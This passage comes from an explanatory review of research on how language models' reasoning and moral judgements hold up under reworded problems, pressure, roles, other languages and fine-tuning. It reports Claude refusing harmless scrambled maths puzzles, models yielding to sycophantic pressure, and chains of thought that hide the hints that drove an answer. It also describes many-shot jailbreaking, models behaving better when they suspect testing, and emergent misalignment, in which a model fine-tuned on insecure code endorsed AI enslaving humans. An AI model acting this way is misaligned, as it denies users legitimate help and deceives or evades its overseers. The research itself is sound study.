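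Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary formatting. But each test requires a model to both unscramble the text and do the mathematics, and a model that can't unscramble a question can't attempt the mathematics. Unscrambling is unusually hard for language models because they process text as tokens, and a word spelled backwards is split into odd fragments. All the models did fairly well when the rewriting only swapped one word for another, which suggests that the other rewritings mostly interfered with reading the questions rather than with the mathematics.

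As in the dispute over the towers, some failures may come from a limit on answer length. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong. The limit probably cut off many attempts by one small model, Nemotron-7B, which averaged 27,000 tokens and got nothing right when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle. But the limit can't explain every failure, because Qwen3-30B averaged 13,000 tokens on the column version and still almost always failed.

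The researchers also tried a test with no scrambling, in which a model had to solve several unrelated problems in one go and only the last one counted. All the open-weight models did worse on a problem when it came after others. The researchers then measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, in some of these models. While the models worked on the last problem, 10 to 16.5 per cent of the attention in their middle and late layers went to the earlier problems and their solutions, so a model's own working on earlier problems can apparently interfere with its work on a later one.

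The good results also need caution, because the AIME problems and their answers were public well before GPT-5.4 was released. A model that unscrambles one of these problems may recognise it. The DataAlchemy experiments avoided this risk. GPT-5.4's 3 per cent loss is good evidence that it can unscramble a problem and then answer it as it would the original, but much weaker evidence about how it reasons on problems it has never seen.

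### A refusal is not a wrong answer

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent on average, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but mostly because it refused to attempt the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that its safety training caused the refusals. People sometimes disguise a forbidden request by scrambling it, and a competition problem spelled backwards looks similar to such a request.

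A refusal scores zero, like a wrong answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, as with Luria's villagers and the bears. If the researchers' suspicion is right, Claude's norm against disguised requests failed to transfer, and Claude applied it to harmless puzzles. Users would still be left without a solution, but more practice in mathematics wouldn't help.

### Typing errors and garbled numbers

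Typing errors seem to be an exception to the strong models' robustness. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in a tenth of the words in each question, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the letter beside it. On four sets of 100 questions, the neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's average score from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent when it answered without a chain of thought, and from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent when it reasoned at length first.

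Zhu and colleagues think that longer reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. This is plausible, but a gap of about six points on 400 questions could be partly chance. Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" hardly affected the open-weight models they tested, so prompt length wasn't the problem. A misspelled word breaks into fragments that a model has rarely seen, which affect both the model's input and where its attention goes.

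In mathematics, much of the damage came from garbled numbers. Zhu and colleagues looked at GSM8K problems that four open-weight models had solved before the researchers swapped letters and digits. The models then got 77 per cent wrong if a swap had changed a number, and 33 per cent if it hadn't. But a swap that turns 48 into 84 produces a different problem with a different answer, so a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong, as a person would be. Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the meaning, which isn't true of these cases, though they recognise that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text.

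This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Golsefid, whose misspellings left every number intact and did not hurt o4-mini's performance. The 33 per cent loss is still a weakness, since a person would usually read past a couple of misspelled words. But it comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and a model with 70 billion lost much less.

### The same sum in a new story

A less artificial test changes a problem's story but keeps the arithmetic. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite GSM8K problems, so that a plague infecting a town might become a rumour spreading through it. The numbers and the answer stayed the same, and human reviewers checked every problem that was kept.

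Across 14 models, scores fell by an average of 1.2 points when problems were only paraphrased, 2.4 when they had new names and numbers from *GSM-Symbolic*, and 4.0 when they had a new story. When the names, numbers and story all changed, scores fell by 8.3 points, more than the sum of the separate losses. The largest average drop was 13.5 points, on problems from GSM-Plus that the researchers had given new stories. GSM-Plus had already altered the original problems in several other ways. Reasoning models did only slightly better than the rest. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting lost 2.6 points with a new story and 7.6 when the names and numbers changed as well.

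These figures make models look somewhat worse than they are. Singh and colleagues first tested the new versions on three other models. If all three got a version right, or all three got it wrong, the researchers kept it only if its wording fell within a middle range of similarity to the original. The filter therefore favoured versions that only some of the models got right. With the strictest setting, the average loss reached about 28 per cent, so the size of the effect depends partly on how strict the researchers made the filter. Some versions were also harder than the originals. In one problem a shopper spends all but $11 of her $1,100, while in a rewritten version she has 1 per cent of it left, which adds a calculation.

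Still, Singh and colleagues found a clear sign that models were recalling answers from memory. In a few faulty versions, changed numbers made the old answer wrong, but models sometimes still gave it. The method's results outside mathematics agree with this. Models lost about 5 per cent on rewritten questions from a popular 2022 test, and nothing on rewritten questions from a test released in November 2025. If the problem had been handling new stories, rewriting should have lowered scores on the recent test too.

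Mathematicians can make changes that are much harder for models to handle than a new story. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants try to tell from a model's internal workings whether its correct answers are robust. For the competition, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues turned olympiad problems into short programs that compute the answer from the inputs. In a triangle problem, for example, the side lengths can vary as long as they meet certain conditions. Experts also edited problems in ways that exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions without changing the answer. On one problem, such an edit reduced the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 70 to 20 per cent. On another, rephrasing alone reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100 to 60 per cent.

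The organisers chose these as examples of large drops, so they may be far from typical. But they show that a strong model can solve a problem every time in one wording and fail it fairly often in another. It also seems hard to predict when this will happen. The organisers' two early attempts to predict it from a model's internal signals were right 58 and 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

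### Believable conclusions

People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about. They are more likely to accept a bad argument if its conclusion sounds true, which psychologists call a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models the same newly written problems, making their study one of the few to compare the two directly.

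The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models both nearly always chose the logical ending, even though it contradicted common knowledge. Syllogisms were harder. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students, but people often accept the conclusion because it is believable. Both people and models are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors.

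The Wason selection task was the hardest. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, people scored no better than chance overall, though the slowest 15 per cent beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Models were generally more accurate than people, and they also did better with realistic rules.

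The similarities extended to single problems, since on the two easier tasks models tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer. When given a few worked examples, one model, Chinchilla, went from showing a strong content effect on the sentence task to answering nearly perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may have picked up a bad habit by accurately copying people's mistakes from the text. Or people and models may have developed the same habit separately, because most of what they encounter is believable and believable conclusions are usually correct. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Training a model on text without such mistakes might, but nobody has an easy way to produce enough of it.

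Newer models vary widely in how much their scores depend on whether logic agrees with intuition. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared scores when the two agreed and when they didn't. Twelve models did better when the two agreed. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 in a weak one. But half of the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers classed the conclusions of these syllogisms as unbelievable. A model that says "incorrect" too often would therefore appear to have a belief bias. The small gaps in the best models are more informative, since a model with either a strong belief bias or a strong tendency to say "incorrect" would be unlikely to produce them.

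Scale and training may have reduced the bias without removing its source. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes earlier work that traced how models process syllogisms and found a mechanism for logic that doesn't depend on content, but is entangled with knowledge of the world. The paper's own system avoids the problem by having a language model translate each argument into formal logic and leaving the verdict to a theorem prover. It was an entry in a 2026 contest that, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), scored systems by

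$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

where CE is the content effect. A system keeps its full accuracy score only if believability makes no difference to its answers.

### When the problem itself is wrong

Doing well on syllogisms requires accepting the premises, even false ones such as "all mammals walk". Other tests reward questioning the premises, and models do much worse on them. Golsefid also made problems unanswerable to see whether models would object instead of giving a number. When essential information was missing, all four models objected in 92 to 95 per cent of cases, so they would probably notice what is missing from the problem about the 84-euro bill.

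A model should object to an impossible premise, such as minus three children sharing a bill. The three stronger models objected only 7 or 8 per cent of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest, objected 47 per cent of the time. The prompt required a final number in a fixed format, which may have discouraged objections, although the models still pointed out missing information.

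People do this too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of them worked out a number. Models seem to have thoroughly learned the classroom convention of accepting a problem as given.

The newest models have the same weakness in longer tasks. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) split 620 problems in science and mathematics into conversations of 3 to 13 turns and introduced one flaw into each. The flaws included changes to how the problem was stated, such as a change of units or a missing condition, as well as false premises or altered data, misleading remarks about the reasoning, and pressure to reach a certain conclusion. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with the same task without the flaw.

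| Where the flaw was | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the problem | 9.4 | 4.3 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| Evidence | 21.7 | 15.4 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Reasoning | 50.7 | 43.3 | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Conclusion | 31.5 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 41.6 |

Models seldom detected that anything was wrong. Altered data lowered scores by 34 to 53 points, but the models went through the steps almost as smoothly as before. When the effects of a flaw spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, they lasted to the end 83 per cent of the time.

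Being good at the undisturbed task was little protection. Without a flaw, GPT-5.6 solved 96.4 per cent of the tasks in one comparison and Claude Opus 5 solved 89.1 per cent. A false premise reduced these to about 65 and 72 per cent, which reversed their order. (Claude Opus 5 was also the automatic grader. It didn't know which model it was grading, and two human experts had to agree with it, but it may still have favoured its own way of reasoning.)

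A correct final answer counted only if the whole solution was valid, so a model that went along with one bad remark could fail a task even if it got the right result. This strict scoring may be why a single remark that confused correlation with causation lowered scores by 88 points on average. Lyu and colleagues also didn't test any people, and a chemist whose colleague hands over plausible but altered data may well get the wrong answer too.

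### Do people hold up any better?

The young sellers in Delhi lost 35 points on imaginary sales as the goods and pricing became unfamiliar, while GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent when researchers scrambled competition problems. The two changes have little in common, so these results don't show that the model's skill transfers far better than the children's. Scrambling the text makes a problem harder to read without changing the mathematics, whereas a new price is no harder to read than an old one. The closest match for the sellers' test is probably a new story for a familiar sum, which lowered models' scores by about 4 points.

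That is still a much smaller loss, but the models had learned from an enormous number of word problems set in every sort of story, so plagues and rumours were both familiar to them, whereas a child who sells onions has mostly practised on problems about onions. High scores also make losses look small. Rewording lowered o4-mini's score by only 1.5 points in Golsefid's study, but its error rate rose from 2% to 3.5%.

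Researchers also choose changes that they expect to trouble models, such as swapped letters, which are hard for a system that reads tokens but easy for a person. A test that banned pen and paper would instead put people at a disadvantage, as it did the Delhi schoolchildren. A fair comparison would give people and models the same changed problems, chosen without looking at which ones either group gets wrong.

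Lampinen and colleagues came closest to this, and their results are the best evidence that people and models fail in similar ways. Both did well on easy logic problems regardless of content and relied more on familiar content as the logic got harder. On the card task, however, people mostly chose the two cards mentioned in the rule, while models made that mistake less often and were more likely to choose a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as the F.

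## Behavioural tests: do models keep epistemic and moral norms when conditions change?

A model can answer every arithmetic question correctly and still make up an answer when a question has none, agree with a user who is wrong, or explain an answer with reasons that played no part in producing it. These are failures of reasoning norms (philosophers call them epistemic norms), not of skill. Researchers test for them by removing a fact needed to answer a question, objecting to a correct answer, or adding a hint. They test moral norms by rewording a dilemma, giving the model a different role, or switching to another language.

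### Admitting that a question has no answer

A vet prescribes prednisone for a dog at 5 milligrams per kilo, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which determines the dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lacked a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight. Others contained a false premise, depended on personal taste, or asked about events after the model's training text ended. The researchers made the mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary word problems. A model abstained successfully if it answered "I don't know", pointed out the gap or requested clarification.

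Models almost always abstained on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models abstained about equally often whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training two chat models for reasoning made them abstain 24 per cent less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most. One of the resulting models, s1, often made up facts that the questions left out. When the researchers let s1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another.

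Both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' written solutions, so this comparison doesn't test reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released the model after each stage of post-training. Training it to imitate good answers and then to follow people's preferences mostly improved abstention, though not on questions that lacked context. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then reduced abstention, as one would expect when only correct answers are rewarded.

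Kirichenko and colleagues blame a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But some of their results suggest that the models often had the skill and didn't follow the norm. The chains of thought expressed doubt before the models gave a definite answer, and an instruction describing when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more. The doubts alone are weak evidence, because s1's training made it second-guess itself on answerable questions too. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers more direct evidence, reporting that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

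The four models in Golsefid's study did much better, nearly always objecting to missing information. The difference probably comes from the questions rather than from progress in the models, since one of the four, GPT-4o-mini, is about as old as most of the models in *AbstentionBench*. A gap in a school problem may be easier to notice than a missing detail in a patient's history.

### Holding on to a correct answer

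In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues responded to models' answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking if the model was sure. An early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Philippe Laban and colleagues ran a similar experiment the same year and found that ten models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, which lowered their accuracy by 17 per cent.

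Changing an answer is not a fault if the objection is right. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers in mathematics and medicine, and counted corrections separately from new errors. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, moving from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44 per cent of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent. Only the changes to wrong answers clearly break a reasoning norm, though a model that would have agreed with any objection deserves little credit for its corrections.

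People give way to pressure as well, but perhaps not to this kind. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. Three actors drew participants into the error about 32 per cent of the time, but a single actor had hardly any effect. A chatbot usually faces a single objector. (Comparing lines is very easy, and people would probably give way sooner on a medical question.)

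Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to the ratings that developers use in post-training. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. In Heyes's theory, smiles and scowls teach children their community's norms. Raters' approval seems to have taught models in much the same way, but part of what they learned was to agree with users.

In longer tasks, newer models still yield to pressure to reach a particular conclusion, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

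### Giving the real reasons

Suppose a model would answer C to a question but switches to A when the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. A "faithful" chain of thought would mention the professor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than chains that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

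People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them gave position as a reason. They apparently didn't know that position had influenced them, so they weren't lying. A model may likewise fail to mention a hint that influenced its answer without concealing anything. Unlike the shoppers, though, it can be asked to look back at a prompt that contains the hint.

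Planted hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models, for example, whether one river is longer than another and, in a separate conversation, whether the second is longer than the first. Some models systematically answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened on 13 per cent of question pairs with GPT-4o-mini, but on 0.37 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

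DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well on this test, although they had not mentioned most of the hints in Chen's. A single faithfulness score for each model would hide this difference. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, similarly concludes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and chain of thought.

Researchers have also built automatic detectors to judge whether a chain of thought is faithful. A detector's verdict shouldn't change when the chain is paraphrased. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14,996 chains from eight kinds of model. The verdicts were often unstable, but more than 80 per cent of the instability came from random variation between runs and would have appeared even if the text had stayed the same. For the two detectors they highlight, altering the text accounted for changed verdicts in only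 5 and 7 per cent of cases, whereas the researchers had predicted more than 25 per cent.

This finding is about the detectors, not the models whose reasoning they judge. All the existing detectors became less accurate when the subject, model or language changed. When the language changed, one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But a researcher who runs a detector only once before a change and once after it could easily mistake noise for a loss of faithfulness. Combining four runs was a simple remedy, and it worked almost as well as the detector that Mohammad and colleagues designed to withstand such changes.

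They also prove that if a faithful model and an unfaithful one respond identically to every change a tester makes, no detector that sees only those responses can tell them apart. Repeating the same test can't solve this problem, but testers can add new kinds of change or look inside the model.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so researchers often test whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to four models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas pitted self-interest against the common good, and others a moral rule against the best overall result.

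People tend to judge causing harm by acting more harshly than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, and the models had a stronger form of it. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes the pattern in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't.

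The models also tended to answer "no" whether they were asked about doing something or about not doing it. Cheung and colleagues tested this by asking both versions of everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. People given the same dilemmas were clearly steadier. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

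The tendency to answer "no" isn't limited to moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the opposite tendency, because survey respondents often agree with whatever the question says. Instead, models leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. The biases probably came from training the model to be a good chatbot, not from the text that people wrote. This is only one family of models, but if the result holds more widely, models have learned a habit of caution that overrides a human norm of consistency,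 more than they have lost the norm itself.

### A deer on the road

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias with many more dilemmas. In one, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying on the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will ask them to do it. In the second, your friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should say yes to the first and no to the second. A model that says no to both leaves the deer suffering in one case and lets it die in the other.

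The researchers put 218 such pairs to eight models, five of which appear in the table.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

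Lee and colleagues compared a smaller model with a larger one in three families, and the larger one had less omission bias in each. Gemini had the least of all, but it often made the opposite mistake of intervening in both versions.

These rates would be lower for a typical set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave firmly opposed answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Average omission bias was about 30 per cent on these dilemmas and 17 per cent on a random sample of all those they prepared.

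It is also debatable whether saying no twice is always a mistake. Many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who gave that principle enough weight could say no twice without contradicting themselves. A more practical problem is that "no" always means doing nothing in this test, so a model that simply leans towards the word "no" would appear to have omission bias.

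Models had less omission bias on average when the prompt asked them to reason first, or to state a moral principle and then apply it. They had more when the prompt asked for a tentative answer, an argument against it and then a final answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that an uncertain model starts with "no" and then finds reasons for it. But the prompts that reduced omission bias also led models to intervene in both versions more often, so some of the improvement came from replacing omission bias with a bias towards intervening.

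### The judgement behind the answer

A model's verdict may not reflect a settled judgement if small changes in wording can reverse it. Oh and Demberg (*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' responses greatly, and they concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

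Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reached a more encouraging conclusion after 1.35 million trials with ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and members of the GPT-5.6 family. A "yes" combines a judgement with a particular word, and usually with a particular place in the printed list of options. To separate these influences, Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a model endorses the course when endorsing it means saying yes, and $p_-$ the probability when endorsing it means saying no. Then

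$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

$z$ measures the model's stance, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour), and $b$ measures the effect of the answer's form. A model that endorses the course 80 per cent of the time under both questions has $z = 0.6$ and $b = 0$. If it endorses the course 5 per cent of the time under the first question and 95 per cent under the second, $z = 0$ and $b = -0.9$. An evaluator who asked only one of the questions would think that this second model had a strong opinion when it had none.

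Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this extreme when it answered without extended thinking. Its average $b$ was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options, though Huang had fewer usable answers from this model than planned. Extended thinking moved this average 0.70 closer to zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias that was harder to find. Its $b$ was only −0.08, so comparing the two questions would not have revealed it. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. A bias against the word "yes" had apparently cancelled this out. Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at its highest reasoning setting, but newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

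Huang also asked each model to rate the two courses of action on numerical scales, with 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. When models instead wrote in their own words what they would do, they committed to one course in 97.5 per cent of responses, and those choices agreed well with their ratings (median correlation 0.87). The wording of a yes/no question mattered most on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided.

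So these models mostly do have stable judgements, but yes/no questions are a poor way to measure them. Similarly, a written test was a poor measure of the market sellers' arithmetic. But Huang changed only the form of the question, never the story. The dilemmas were also well known, so many of them were probably in the training data. The results are therefore good evidence that a judgement survives rewording, but almost no evidence about how a model judges a new situation.

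### Roles and long conversations

Giving a model a different role changes its moral judgements much more than rewording does. When Lee and colleagues had a model play five kinds of philosopher, it took firmly opposed positions on 218 of 657 dilemmas, about a third. The researchers had asked it to reason like a utilitarian or a follower of Kant, so the disagreement isn't a failure. But it supports the suggestion by Leibo and colleagues that a model's answer to "what kind of person am I?" determines which norms it follows.

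*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of role-play with a standard questionnaire about moral values. Larger models' answers varied more between characters than those of smaller models in the same family. This may be because larger models are better at playing characters. If so, greater ability makes a model's norms depend more on its role, although it reduced omission bias in Lee's tests.

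Long prompts can also weaken norms. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant obeyed harmful requests. The more exchanges they included, the more likely the model was to obey the harmful request at the end. The model's weights didn't change, so the norm had not been erased. The model was following the examples in the prompt, much as the students in Zurich gave less when others gave less. The experiment doesn't show whether length alone weakens norms, because each added exchange was also another bad example. Comparing these prompts with equally long but harmless ones helps to separate the two effects.

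### The same dilemma in another language

People judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues asked Spanish and English speakers whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that was about to kill five people. Of those who read the dilemma in their native language, 18 per cent said they would push him, compared with 44 per cent of those who read it in a language they had learned later. When saving the five required only pulling a switch, about 80 per cent of each group said they would do it.

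Later meta-analyses, such as *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (2021), confirmed the effect, but its average size across studies is smaller than in Costa's experiment. It also varies with the kind of dilemma and with how people learned and use the second language. In *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (2017), Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues found that using a foreign language weakened people's attachment to rules against harm without making them care more about the number of lives saved. This suggests that these rules feel less forceful in a language people didn't grow up with, rather than that a foreign language makes people think harder.

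Models' moral judgements also change with the language of the prompt. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare into more than 100 languages and gave them to 19 models. They compared the models' answers with people's answers in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions worldwide. How closely a model agreed with people varied considerably between languages. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that the same model had different preferences in different languages, and that these sometimes differed sharply from human preferences.

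The two effects look alike but may have little in common. Costa's participants had learned their norms in one language and had to apply them in another, so their case is a mild failure to transfer. A model learns from text in many languages, and people who write in Japanese may favour different choices from people who write in Spanish. A model that answers differently in the two languages could therefore be reproducing both sets of norms correctly. If so, its answers in each language should resemble those of the people who speak it. The large departures from human preferences count against this explanation, at least for the models tested in 2024. Sparse training data in some languages or poor translations could explain the variation instead.

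*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models and found that updates did not consistently bring them closer to human judgements. Agreement with the Moral Machine's participants is a questionable goal anyway, since they also preferred to spare people of higher social status.

### Competence or imitation

A model that has read thousands of discussions of the footbridge dilemma can give a thoughtful answer about it without being able to handle a new case. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed ways to tell the difference. UAB Reporter (2026) describes the proposal through the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. The team thinks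 existing tests measure only performance.

They recommend new cases that can't have appeared in the models' training data, and in which the answer people would expect is wrong. Testers should then change one detail at a time. A competent model's answer should change when the detail matters morally. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party. The answer should stay the same when the detail is irrelevant, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should also repeat each case with different wording and formats.

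This is a better test than consistency alone, because a model that answered "no" to every neutral rewording would be consistent but would also miss the surprise party. It resembles the perturbation tests in mathematics, but it is more difficult because people disagree about which details matter morally, while everyone agrees that changing a number changes a sum. The team acknowledges this by calling for separate tests for different cultures. A model could also pass because it had learned from text which details people usually treat as relevant. It isn't clear that this would be mere imitation, since children learn it from other people too.

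In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise the further objection that in standard dilemmas somebody has already selected the relevant facts. In life, people have to notice what matters among many things that don't. Tests of this ability can reverse the usual ranking of models above people. In one comparison, six leading models generally did better than ordinary people on standard moral vignettes, but not on new stories that mixed the morally important features with irrelevant details.

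Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and recommends that readers try the best ones on their own dilemmas. Doing so is a fair test of the models' advice, but it poorly predicts what a model will do when a norm conflicts with its goal.

### Suspicion of being tested

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them to tell which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

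A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But in 2025, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some experiments. This suggests that part of its good conduct had depended on suspecting that it was being tested, and that this part could weaken if nothing maintained it.

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 still voices suspicion of being tested, and does so more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Researchers can exclude the tests in which a model voices suspicion, but this only partly solves the problem, because a model that leaves a professor's hint out of its chain of thought may leave out its suspicions too.

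## Further training: how norms in models are overwritten or made to last

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better without any change to its weights. Further training does change the weights, so it could destroy a norm altogether, much as a small population can lose a craft. Developers often update their models, and customers fine-tune them, usually without thinking about the model's norms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Since 2025, researchers have also studied a stranger effect, in which training a model to do one narrow kind of bad thing makes it behave badly in general.

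### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The researchers first reported this in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means conduct that departs from what people want of a model.

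Researchers measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. GPT-4o gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time after this training and never gave them before. GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini hardly gave any. A model that is good at applying lessons to new cases may also apply harmful lessons widely.

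In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. The model's behavior on other tasks therefore depended on why the assistant seemed to be writing the code, as well as on the code itself.

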